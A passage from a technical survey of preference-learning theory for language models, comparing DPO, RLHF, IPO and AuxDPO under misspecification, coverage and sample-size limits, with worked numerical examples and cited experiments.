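to the candidate's penalty. This number lies between −1 and 1, so one text can't outweigh many others. In the example, the mostly right policy beats the mostly wrong one by about 0.37 per text, at 10 tokens and at 100. With this method, D² is at most a constant times ε², plus the usual statistical error. However, the learner has to find the strongest rival for each candidate, which is impractical for a large network.

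Rohatgi and colleagues also show that methods needing less computation can't do much better than cloning in the worst case. Any method that fits the tokens one step at a time incurs a factor of order H on some problem, even if it knows the expert's exact probabilities. In the problem they construct, every token position has its own parameters and ε² is only 2^(−H), so the theorem limits what one can guarantee but is little evidence about typical errors. For a simple class of models with fixed features, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to one that grows more slowly than every power of H, at least for the functions they consider. This doesn't rule out a factor of √H. When texts contain only two kinds of token, they can reduce the factor to H/K by learning blocks of K tokens together, but the computation required rises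 steeply with K.

### DPO and the choice of pairs

With preference data, the mixture of comparisons adds another source of trouble. Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection. Among all the implicit rewards r that the class can express, DPO returns the one that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) · KL( P*(y beats y′) ‖ P_r(y beats y′) ),

where n(y, y′) is the number of times raters compared the pair, P* is the true probability and P_r the one that r predicts. (They call this divergence reverse KL, but it averages over the true outcomes, so it is a forward KL in the terms used here.)

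If the class can express r*, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter, as long as the comparisons link all the responses. Otherwise the result is a compromise among the terms, and the counts determine it. Similarly, the slope of a straight line fitted to points on a curve depends on where along the curve most of the points lie.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference model, and policies with a single parameter θ:

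π(1), π(2), π(3) ∝ e^θ, e^(−θ), 1.

The implicit rewards of the first, second and third responses are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. The second response is the best, so θ should be negative. But a negative θ also ranks the first response below the third, although the first is better.

Let β = 10 and suppose that nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. The true difference is 1, so DPO sets βθ = 1, or θ = 0.1. The policy becomes (0.367, 0.301, 0.332). It now gives the best response least often, and the average reward falls from 1.000 to about 0.968. RLHF with the true reward moves θ the other way, to about −0.05, and raises the average reward to about 1.017. (This uses an approximation for large β. The exact optimum gives about 1.018.)

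The same calculation for other mixtures of comparisons shows how much depends on them:

| Method and comparisons | θ | Average reward | Average reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPO, nearly all between 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| DPO, nearly all between 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| DPO, nearly all between 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
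| DPO, equal numbers of each | −0.043 | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 1.017 | 1.009 |

When most comparisons are between the second and third responses, the average reward is highest, but the policy has moved so far from the reference policy that the KL penalty outweighs the gain. The trained policy is therefore worse than the reference policy on the objective that DPO is supposed to maximise.

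RLHF with the true reward can't end up with a lower average reward than the reference model in this way, if the class contains the reference model and the optimiser finds the maximum. The reference model's KL penalty is zero, so its objective value equals its average reward. The RLHF policy's objective value is at least as high, and because the penalty subtracted from its average reward can't be negative, its average reward is also at least as high.

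The reason some mixtures work and others don't follows from an identity in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* by Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025). A small change to the policy raises the RLHF objective exactly when it lowers the average of

[ (r*(y) − r*(y′)) − (r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) ]²

over pairs of responses drawn from the current policy, with the sampling probabilities held fixed. RLHF thus weights errors by how often the policy itself gives the two responses, whereas DPO weights them by how often raters compared them. With β = 10 the policy stays nearly uniform, so all three pairs count equally. Writing u for βθ, the squared errors add up to

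(u − 1)² + (u + 2)² + (2u + 1)²,

which is smallest at u = −0.5. This is the RLHF solution, θ = −0.05, and DPO with equal numbers of comparisons comes close to it. Equal numbers are not a general remedy, because the right weights change as the policy moves away from uniform.

This happens even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, exact optimisation and a reference model that gives each of the three responses with probability 1/3. Adding more comparisons in the same proportions would leave θ at 0.1.

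### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues base their remedy on the fact that some parts of the reward do not affect the RLHF solution when the class is small. In their example, changing θ slightly from zero only moves probability between the first two responses. Whether this raises the expected reward depends only on the difference between their rewards. The rewards (1, 2, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore lead to the same policy when β is large. The class can express the second set but not the first, and their difference, (1.5, 1.5, 0), has no effect on the RLHF solution.

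AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response and fits the offsets together with the policy. It permits only offsets that leave the RLHF solution unchanged, which means that

E_ref[ δ(y) · ∇ log π_ref(y) ] = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. With βθ = −0.5 and offsets of (1.5, 1.5, 0), the example's comparisons fit perfectly, and it no longer matters which pairs raters saw most often. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the method approaches the RLHF policy for the true reward when β is large and the data are unlimited. After training, one discards the offsets and keeps the policy.

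A simulation of the example used 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of every other pair. DPO reduced the average reward from 1 to 0.895, while AuxDPO raised it to 1.199. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO reached 1.17 and AuxDPO 1.20. The DPO results match β = 1, for which the exact RLHF optimum is near θ = −1, with an average reward of about 1.42. In both runs, AuxDPO moved toward this optimum but stopped about halfway, at θ = −0.5, the value that the large-β approximation gives.

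They also tested AuxDPO on language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some runs trained on the same kind of questions as the test, and others on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers Llama-3.1-8B gave on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. IPO is the squared-loss relative of DPO, and DPOP is a variant that penalises the policy for making chosen responses less likely.

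| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro questions | 25.37 | 46.60 | 47.17 | 48.25 | 51.95 |
| UltraFeedback | 25.37 | 27.06 | 31.73 | 32.64 | 39.26 |

A second test measured how often each model gave the better of two responses a higher score. It covered three models, two benchmarks and both kinds of training data. AuxDPO produced the largest improvement in 11 of the 12 combinations, and IPO did in the other.

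These gains are large, but they may not come from correcting misspecification. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than there are offsets (two per record), so the gradients for the recorded responses are probably linearly independent. If they are, only all-zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly on those responses, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty computed on each small batch and add a term that keeps the offsets from vanishing. The offsets that help in practice must therefore violate the exact constraint on the data, and could be acting as a general regulariser that stops the policy from fitting every label.

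Runs that trained fewer parameters are better evidence, because misspecification should hurt performance most there. Gopalan and colleagues varied the number of trainable layers and repeated each run with 20 random seeds. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when only the last block of the network, or a small adapter inside that block, was trainable. The constraint is also easier to enforce exactly with so few parameters. Comparing AuxDPO with ordinary regularisers of similar strength would help to separate the two explanations.

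### Which class fails

RLHF did better than DPO in the three-response example because it had the true reward. In practice it has to learn the reward, and the reward model's class may be too small. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods when the policy class, the reward class, both or neither is too small, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge each policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty.

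| True reward in the reward class? | Optimal policy in the policy class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes strictly better |
| No | No | A tie if the two classes match; otherwise either can win |

The second row uses the same family of policies but with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The first two responses are equally good, so a symmetric set of comparisons favors neither. DPO stays at the uniform policy, where θ = 0. RLHF can do better by choosing one of the two good responses almost always. With β = 0.1, the value is 0.890 for RLHF and 0.667 for DPO. A tabular class would allow 0.959, because it could split its probability between the good responses and avoid the bad one.

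This is the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL from the earlier example. RLHF maximises its objective by dropping a good answer, and since θ = 10 and θ = −10 give the same objective value, which answer it drops is a matter of chance.

In the third row, the policy class is tabular, and the reward model is instead restricted to place the third response's reward halfway between the other two. The best fit to the same comparisons is then a constant reward, so RLHF does not move from the reference model and stays at 0.667, while DPO reaches 0.959. The raters' preferences and the restriction on the rewards are the same in the two cases. Each method fails when the restriction applies to the function it fits to the comparisons.

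Swamy and colleagues proved that when the reward and policy classes are both too small but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO fit the same function and return the same policy. Shi and colleagues add that online DPO, which keeps comparing new responses from the current policy, can beat both. In their example, the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, β = 1, and θ can't exceed 2. A calculation for this case gives ordinary DPO a value of about 15.6, at θ = 0.76. Online DPO reaches the limit, θ = 2, where the value is about 20.3, because the policy produces poor responses less often as it improves, so pairs containing them lose weight in the loss.

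However, new comparisons don't always help. If the rewards are 12, 12 and 0, online DPO stays at the uniform policy, as offline DPO does. Shi and colleagues found numerically that it also stays there with a sampler designed to make the DPO gradient resemble that of the RLHF objective. The resemblance depends on the implicit reward being nearly right, which it isn't for any policy in this class.

If one class is larger than the other and both are misspecified, either method can perform better, although some of the examples are artificial. In one, RLHF beats DPO by 0.729 to 0.667 with a reward class that contains a single wrong function, which happens to favour one of the two good responses. In another, a larger reward class makes RLHF worse because the learned reward is twice the true one and the policy moves too far, but the difference in value is only about 0.000005. These examples rule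 out a general ranking of the two methods, but they don't show how large the difference is for real models.

### Why the policy may be harder to represent

Shi and colleagues argue that the second row of the table is more likely than the third for a policy and a reward model of the same size. As with the rhyming couplet, the policy has to allow for every way the text could continue. Their formula for the optimal policy uses a value q* for each token, given the text so far. For the last token, q* is the reward of the finished response. For any earlier token, it is

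q*(token) = β · log E_ref[ exp( q*(next token) / β ) ],

where the average runs over the tokens with which the reference model might continue. The policy therefore has to represent a mixture of the reward and the reference model's own habits. If the reward of a text depends on a few simple features, q* may still depend on many.

This can be a disadvantage even when both classes contain their targets. In a two-token task, Shi and colleagues let the first token's direct contribution to the reward depend on only k of its d features. Training a reward model with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero then keeps its average squared error in reward differences to at most order √(k · log d / n), ignoring smaller factors. For DPO, the first token's value also includes what is likely to follow, so it can depend on all d features, and the error is at least of order d/n.

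The theorem shows this advantage only up to a certain number of comparisons, because d/n falls faster than the square root as n grows. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and 100,000 comparisons, the two expressions are 0.1 for DPO and 0.03 for the reward model, if we ignore the constants. With ten million comparisons, they are 0.001 and 0.003. The theorem then no longer shows that the reward model is more accurate, but it doesn't show that DPO is more accurate either.

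The accompanying experiments used GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, and prompts from a safety dataset. An existing harmlessness model served as the true reward. To weaken the policy class, Shi and colleagues froze the first half of the network's blocks. To weaken the reward class, they trained only the last block and a linear output layer. Each experiment compared RLHF with online DPO across three random seeds.

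RLHF did better than DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was weakened, while DPO did better when only the reward model was weakened. DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the especially weak reward model. These results follow the pattern in the table, but they don't isolate the effect of misspecification. Freezing layers also changes how easily training reduces the loss, and the weak reward model was trained on a finite dataset, so some of its error may be estimation error. Online DPO also has an advantage over an offline learner because its loss uses true preferences between newly generated responses.

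A separate experiment trained offline on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. Both the DPO policy and the reward model predicted at least 85% of the training labels correctly. As the dataset shrank, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on labels for both which response was better and which was safer. The two networks were almost the same size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. This fits the argument that the token-level target is harder to learn from limited data.

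## How coverage, richness and sample size depend on one another

Enlarging the policy class is the obvious remedy for misspecification, but it makes the other assumptions harder to satisfy. It takes more comparisons to pick a good policy out of a larger class, and the class contains more policies that favour responses the data rarely include. If the class Π contains the optimal policy, the earlier bounds for DPO combine into a loss of value of order

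κ · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of comparisons, C is the coverage coefficient and κ is the factor that grows with the range of the rewards. A richer class raises log|Π| and often raises C and κ too, and more comparisons have to make up for all three.

### The price of a larger class

The part of this formula that doesn't involve coverage or rewards, log(|Π|/δ)/n, is the estimation term from the behaviour-cloning bound, which assumes that the class contains its target. With a million policies and 10,000 comparisons, log|Π|/n is 0.0014. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives a more general error of order √(log|Π|/n), which doesn't need the class to contain the target and is 0.037 for the same numbers. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 requires about 14,000 comparisons at the faster rate and 14 million at the slower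 one. Misspecification can therefore increase the number of comparisons needed to find even the best policy in the class.

A language model also belongs to a finite class, because computers store its weights with limited precision. Eight billion weights of 16 bits each allow 2^(128 billion) settings, so log|Π| is about 9 × 10¹⁰. Reducing log|Π|/n to 0.01 would take nine trillion comparisons. This estimate is far too pessimistic, since many settings give nearly the same policy and fine-tuning never comes close to most of the others.

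For infinite classes, and for finite ones this large, theorists replace log|Π| with a measure that ignores such duplicates, such as the logarithm of the covering number. The covering number is the smallest number of policies such that every policy in the class is close to one of them. For 16 weights between −1 and 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has about 200^16 points, whose logarithm is only about 85. This logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

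Another choice is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit noise. It is the average product of sign and score when each of n recorded responses gets a random sign and the scores are chosen from the class to match the signs as closely as possible. If the scores are linear in features of length at most 1, with weights of length at most W, the complexity is at most W/√n. If a tabular class can give every response its own score between −B and B, and no response occurs twice, the complexity is B for every n. Such a class can fit any labels, so a good fit is not evidence that it will predict new ones.

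Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use this measure to bound how far DPO's loss on new comparisons exceeds the lowest possible loss. They study neural networks whose scores are clipped to lie between −B and B. Their bound adds an approximation term, which falls as the network grows, a term for preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model, eight times the Rademacher complexity, and

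2 · log(1 + e^(2B)) · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

A larger network reduces the approximation term but can increase the Rademacher complexity, and Wills and colleagues don't say which size is best for a given n. When the input has many dimensions, the approximation term falls very slowly as the network grows. If the best score function is only Lipschitz (its slope is bounded), halving the term requires multiplying the product of depth and width by 4 for 8 input dimensions and by 2^250 for 1,000.

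With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the displayed term alone is 0.058. Wills and colleagues convert excess loss into preference accuracy, which is how often the policy makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other response than the reference model does. An excess loss of 0.058 could lower accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. Guaranteeing a drop of at most 5 points would take more than 21 million comparisons, even without the other terms. The bound has no coverage coefficient because it applies only to pairs like those in the data.

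Clipping shows how richness and coverage conflict. Suppose the implicit reward must lie between −B and B, β = 1, and the data come from the reference model. The figures below are calculated from the formulas above, with κ set to one over the curvature of the logistic loss at the largest possible reward difference.

| Limit B | Most one-sided win rate the class can represent | Largest coverage coefficient C | C · κ² |
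|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.7 | 70 |
| 1 | 88% | 7.4 | 670 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 55 | 175,000 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 10¹³ |

At B = 0.5, the class can't represent the 75% win rate in the sky example. Raising B to 1 fixes this but increases the number of comparisons the bound requires about tenfold. Raising B from 1 to 2 multiplies that number by another 260. These are worst cases, and Kim and colleagues call the usual exponential factor for curvature "crude".

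Developers also shrink the class without changing the network. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a restriction on the class because it limits how far the weights can move from their starting point. They treat an added penalty for making a trusted policy's responses unlikely the same way. Both methods can keep a policy away from responses that the data don't cover, but they can also exclude the optimal policy.

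### Preferences that no reward can fit

Some misfit remains however rich the class is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that one response beats another is a difference of two rewards. Going round any three responses, these differences must sum to zero:

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0.

Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl, written I, as the average square of this sum over three independent draws from the data distribution. They prove that it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Preferences can violate the model without being cyclic. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.75, then under the model A beats C with probability 0.9. If A beats C with probability only 0.75, the sum is log 3 instead of zero.

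Under some regularity conditions, a sufficiently rich class can reduce the excess loss to I/24 or less. If all true and predicted win rates also lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²I/6. The three raters whose pooled preferences form a circle provide a test of these bounds. Each answer beats the next with probability 2/3, so the log-odds around the circle sum to 3 · log 2. Three draws from a uniform distribution over the three answers are all different with probability 2/9, so I = (2/9)(3 · log 2)² ≈ 0.96.

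By symmetry, the best reward function for this circle is a constant. Its excess loss is 0.038, between the limits of 0.018 and 0.040. A larger network and more comparisons would not reduce it.

### Why full coverage was not enough

In the three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues, the reference model is uniform, so no policy can have a coverage coefficient above 3, yet DPO lowers the average reward.

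This is compatible with the theorem by Song and colleagues that global coverage is sufficient for DPO, because the theorem also assumes an average squared reward error of at most ε on the data. No reward function in Gopalan and colleagues' class makes this error small, because the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the class contains only rewards of the form u, −u and 0, with the same constant added to all three.

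When nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO chooses u = 1. With the most favourable constant, the errors are −1, 2 and −1, so ε is 2. The theorem's bound, C√ε, is then about 4.2, although the rewards differ by at most 2. The actual loss of value with β = 10 is only about 0.10, so the theorem holds but gives no useful guarantee. Changing the mixture of comparisons doesn't make the bound useful, because the smallest possible ε in this class is 0.5, at u = −0.5, and the bound is still 2.1.

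Realizability without coverage isn't enough either, as the couplet showed for the tabular class. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that even infinitely many records determine the preference probabilities only for responses that the data distribution can produce.

With unlimited data, an exact optimiser and Bradley–Terry preferences, coverage and realizability are enough for a guarantee. Realizability means that the class contains a policy with no error on the data, so the minimiser must match that policy there. Coverage extends this accuracy to the responses the learned policy generates. The coverage needed depends on the class, and a small class sometimes needs no data on the best response.

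### Learning about a response that nobody compared

Song and colleagues' Example 6.1 has three responses described by two features. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy class has the same form, and the reference model is uniform. Raters compare only the first two responses. The printed example uses reward weights of 10 and 1, which would make the first response best and the unseen one worst. The conclusion that DPO correctly favours the unseen response requires the weights in the opposite order, 1 and 10, as here:

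| Response | Features | True reward | Compared? | Reference model | DPO, shared features | DPO, tabular class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes | 0.333 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| Second | (½, ½) | 5.5 | Yes | 0.333 | 0.011 | 0.896 |
| Third | (0, 1) | 10 | No | 0.333 | 0.989 | 0.094 |

The probabilities are for β = 1 and unlimited comparisons, and the last column assumes gradient descent with a separate score for each response.

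The second response beats the first 98.9% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 4.5. Moving from the first response to the second replaces half a unit of the first feature with half a unit of the second feature. Moving from the second response to the third makes the same change, so the reward must rise by another 4.5. DPO therefore raises the third response's probability to 0.989.

It also lowers the probability of both compared responses for every β in the example, even though one of them won almost every time. Researchers had noticed that DPO often makes chosen responses less likely even as the model improves, and Song and colleagues offer this kind of extrapolation as an explanation.

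In the tabular class, training lowers the best response's probability to 0.094, and it would produce the same policy if that response's reward were −100.

In a 2024 simulation, Song and colleagues used 100 responses with 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and a method with a separate reward model raised the best response's probability while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell.

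The same reasoning can fail badly if the features are misleading. Suppose the third response's true reward is 0 instead of 10. The comparisons don't change, so DPO with shared features still gives it a probability of 0.989, and the average reward falls from 2.17 under the reference model to about 0.06. The class no longer contains the true reward but still fits every recorded comparison perfectly, so only a comparison that includes the third response could expose the error. When a small class makes up for missing data, checking that the class is right would require that same data.

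### Coverage in feature space

A policy that always gives the third response has an infinite coverage coefficient under the earlier definition, because the data never contain that response. A definition based on features gives a finite number. Write φ(y) for the list of features of y and Σ for the average of φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ over the data. Song and colleagues require the average of

φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y)

under every policy to be at most some constant. The expression is small if the data vary a lot in the directions in which y's features point. If the data contain the first two responses equally often, it is 2 for each of them and 10 for the third, so no policy exceeds 10.

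This measure is suitable when the learner knows the level of each reward, but comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. For example, if the features are instead (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the expression is only 4 for the third response. But adding 1 to both weights raises the first two rewards by 1 and the third by 2. Comparisons of the first two responses can't detect this change, so they don't determine how good the third response is.

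Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the average reward on the data before they measure error. Their coverage coefficient C is such that, for every reward function in the class, the average squared error under the optimal policy is at most C times the average squared error on the data. A policy that always gives the third response needs C = 9 in Example 6.1, while no finite C would work in the modified example.

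This definition ties coverage to richness because the inequality must hold for every function in the class. Comparisons among 50 responses provide at most 49 independent differences between lists of features. That can be enough for the 16 features in Song and colleagues' simulation. With 60 features that vary independently, some changes to the weights would not affect any comparison, however many labels the raters supplied. A tabular class has one feature per response, so every response has to appear in the data.

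### When one response wins every comparison

A class can also be too rich for the number of labels on each pair. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one response wins every comparison, the fitted reward difference becomes infinite. Dividing it by β, the strength of the KL penalty, leaves it infinite however large β is.

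This can happen even if raters sometimes disagree. If the true win rate is 80%, three labels all favour the better response with probability 0.51, and five do with probability 0.33. A single label is always unanimous, so a tabular class with one label per pair always has this problem.

In a smaller class, records share parameters, so fitting one limits how the others can be fitted. With linear features, the log-ratios stay finite unless some choice of weights agrees with every recorded label (apart from ties). Such weights are very unlikely to exist with 16 features and 10,000 noisy comparisons. The risk of infinite log-ratios therefore depends on how rich the class is relative to the number of labels, and more records don't reduce it if each one adds its own free parameters.

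Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. Their alternative, IPO, replaces the reward with a response's average win rate q(y) against responses from the data distribution. The optimal policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( q(y)/β ).

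A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so IPO can't change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of e^(1/β). In training, each record contributes the square of

log[ π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ] − log[ π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ] − 1/(2β),

which is smallest at a finite log-ratio. The table shows the probability of A that each method aims for when the reference model gives A and B half the time each and raters compare only these two.

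| β | DPO, A wins 75% | DPO, A wins 100% | IPO, A wins 75% | IPO, A wins 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 1 | 0.924 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.562 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.527 | 1 | 0.506 | 0.512 |

With IPO, β still controls how far the policy moves when the labels are unanimous. A run of labels that agree by chance still causes an error in the policy, but β limits the size of that error.

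IPO doesn't solve the coverage problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its population loss has a unique minimum, but they assume that the data, the reference model and the candidate policies produce the same set of responses. The target also depends on which responses raters compare, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives the formula. Suppose 98% of the responses in the data are gibberish that loses to A and B 99% of the time, and the rest are split equally between A and B. Both then have average win rates of about 98%. With β = 0.1, IPO prefers A to B by odds of only 1.05 to 1, compared with 12 to 1 when the data contain just A and B.

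### One bound for coverage and curvature

Agarwal and colleagues analyse DPO, IPO and several related methods together. Their target is a policy π* in the class that gives the best possible prediction for every pair of responses. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, π* is the usual optimum. They bound the learned policy's distance from π* in terms of the data's coverage and the loss's curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as predictions move away from the best ones.

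Their assumptions explain why both matter. Let ε_n be the excess loss of the learned policy, c the curvature and Δ(y) the error in the log-probability of y, after subtracting its average over the data. Curvature turns a small excess loss into a small error on the data, and coverage carries this over to the responses that π* gives:

E_data[Δ²] ≤ ε_n/c,  E_π*[Δ²] ≤ C · ε_n/c.

If Δ is small for every response, KL(π*‖π̂) is about half the variance of Δ under π*, so it is at most about C · ε_n/(2c). Halving the curvature c therefore raises this bound as much as doubling the coverage coefficient C.

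The condition that Δ is small for every response matters because this version of coverage concerns only the optimal policy. Suppose π* gives the couplet once in a million answers and the learned policy gives it 60% of the time, with A and B still in the right ratio. The average squared error under π* is only 0.0002, but the KL divergence is 0.92. Agarwal and colleagues limit such errors by assuming that all log-probabilities are bounded. For text the bound has to be very loose, because at least one of the 10^470 possible responses has a log-probability of −1,082 or lower.

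For DPO with β = 1, the curvature of the loss at a pair with win rate p is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at a 50% win rate, 0.19 at 75% and 0.001 at 99.9%. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

IPO's better curvature comes partly from having a target that is easier to estimate, since it doesn't need to turn the difference between win rates of 99% and 99.9% into a large difference in reward. IPO also needs a different realizability condition: its target is best for every pair only if win rates themselves behave like differences of scores. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C every time under this condition, but 90% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. These preferences can satisfy at most one of the two conditions, so better curvature doesn't make IPO preferable for every group of raters.

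Agarwal and colleagues tested these ideas in a small study on a standard summarisation benchmark. IPO's squared loss outperformed DPO's logistic loss, which they attribute to its curvature. But the squared loss also stops the log-ratio from growing without limit on unanimous labels, so IPO's advantage could come from less overfitting as well as from faster convergence to its target. Removing the reference model's probabilities from the loss, as some DPO variants do, lowered quality slightly but consistently. Their theory predicts this, because without those probabilities the target no longer depends on how likely each response is under the reference model.

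## How far real datasets and models are from the assumptions

Coverage and realizability depend on an optimal policy or a true reward that nobody knows, so researchers cannot check either one directly on a language model. They can, however, count what a dataset contains and compare different ways of learning from the same labels.

### What a preference dataset contains

UltraFeedback, one of the best-known preference datasets, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, according to Zeng and colleagues. A mixture of open and proprietary models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 supplied the preference labels. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people compared pairs of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

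UltraFeedback stores about 256,000 responses in total. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token responses to each prompt, and Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰².

Most of these sequences are gibberish, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. A fairer count uses perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that a model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. At that level there are about a million plausible responses of 20 tokens and 10³⁰ of 100 tokens, so four stored responses are still a tiny sample.

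The four responses allow six comparisons, which would link all of them in the prompt's comparison graph. Developers often keep fewer. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, note that the version of UltraFeedback made for Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has only two responses per prompt, so each graph is a single edge. When they kept only the opening turns of Open Assistant 2, another public dataset, and required at least three responses per prompt, 4,603 prompts remained.

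The theorems also tend to assume that the reference model produced the data, but UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of other models. Suppose that, for a model's typical 100-token response, the pool assigns each token 0.9 times the probability that the model does. The whole response is then about 38,000 times as likely under the model as under the pool, so the coverage coefficient is at least that large even before training changes the policy.

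Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the same mismatch in terms of three overlapping sets: the responses in the data, those the reference model can give and those with high rewards. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who proved the lower bound for offline learners.)

Both Pan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues state a theorem that a gradient descent step leaves the probability of an uncovered response unchanged. This is too strong, since uncovered responses gained probability in the earlier examples. Kim and colleagues themselves found that after one step on a single pair, a response that wasn't in the data but was similar in meaning to the winner became noticeably more likely.

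### What reward models and policies learn from the same labels

The evidence on model-class richness is indirect. If a policy network and a reward network start from the same weights and train on the same labels, any difference in how well they predict new labels must come from the form of the function each has to learn.

Swamy and colleagues made this comparison with Pythia, a series of small open language models from 2023, on the task of summarising Reddit posts. They trained three scorers: an ordinary reward model, a policy that scores a summary by its log-probability, and DPO's implicit reward. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was highest for the reward model, lower for the policy, and lowest for DPO's implicit reward.

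They then used each scorer to pick the best of N new summaries. As N grew, the scorers' ranking by the quality of their picks came to match their ranking on held-out comparisons exactly.

In the same setting, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that judging a summary needs a simpler function than writing one. Label noise may instead limit every reward model to about the same accuracy, so that size wouldn't matter even if the true reward were complicated.

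A comparison by Zeng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. An ordinary reward model chose correctly 71% of the time on average, and the DPO model's implicit reward 51%, hardly better than guessing. The two were within a percentage point of each other on safety questions and the harder chat questions, but on reasoning the ordinary reward model scored 69% and the implicit reward 47%.

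The experiments support the claim that, with datasets of today's size, the two kinds of model don't learn the same reward. They don't show that the policy class lacks the optimal policy. Every model learned from a finite dataset, so a policy may predict worse because its target takes more data to learn, as in the two-token task of Shi and colleagues.

### Raters who disagree

Pooled preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when each rater follows it and the pooled preferences contain no cycle. Suppose half of the raters prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C 99% of the time, which under the model means they prefer A to C 99.99% of the time. The other half choose at random. In the pooled data, A beats B 74.5% of the time, B beats C 74.5% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. A single reward function that fits the first two rates predicts that A beats C 89.5% of the time.

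Labels from a single judge avoid this, but they can bring back the infinite reward differences that one-sided comparisons imply. For example, Pan and colleagues label their data using a reward model's scores, so the response with the higher score always wins.

It is less clear how much the violation hurts performance in practice, though results from Nash learning from human feedback give some indication. This method fits a model of pairwise preferences without assuming any reward, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Zeng and colleagues cite a summarisation experiment in which it won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. The two methods also optimise differently, so only part of that margin may come from dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption.

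### Online and offline training from the same labels

If poor coverage hurts offline training in practice, a method that samples new responses from the current policy should do better, even if a model trained on the old labels judges them. The experiments below use "online" in this sense, with no new human labels collected.

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most systematic early test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained T5-family models on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, using the IPO loss both offline and online and changing only the source of the responses. Offline runs took their pairs from a fixed dataset. Online runs drew pairs from the current policy, and a preference model trained on that same dataset picked the winners.

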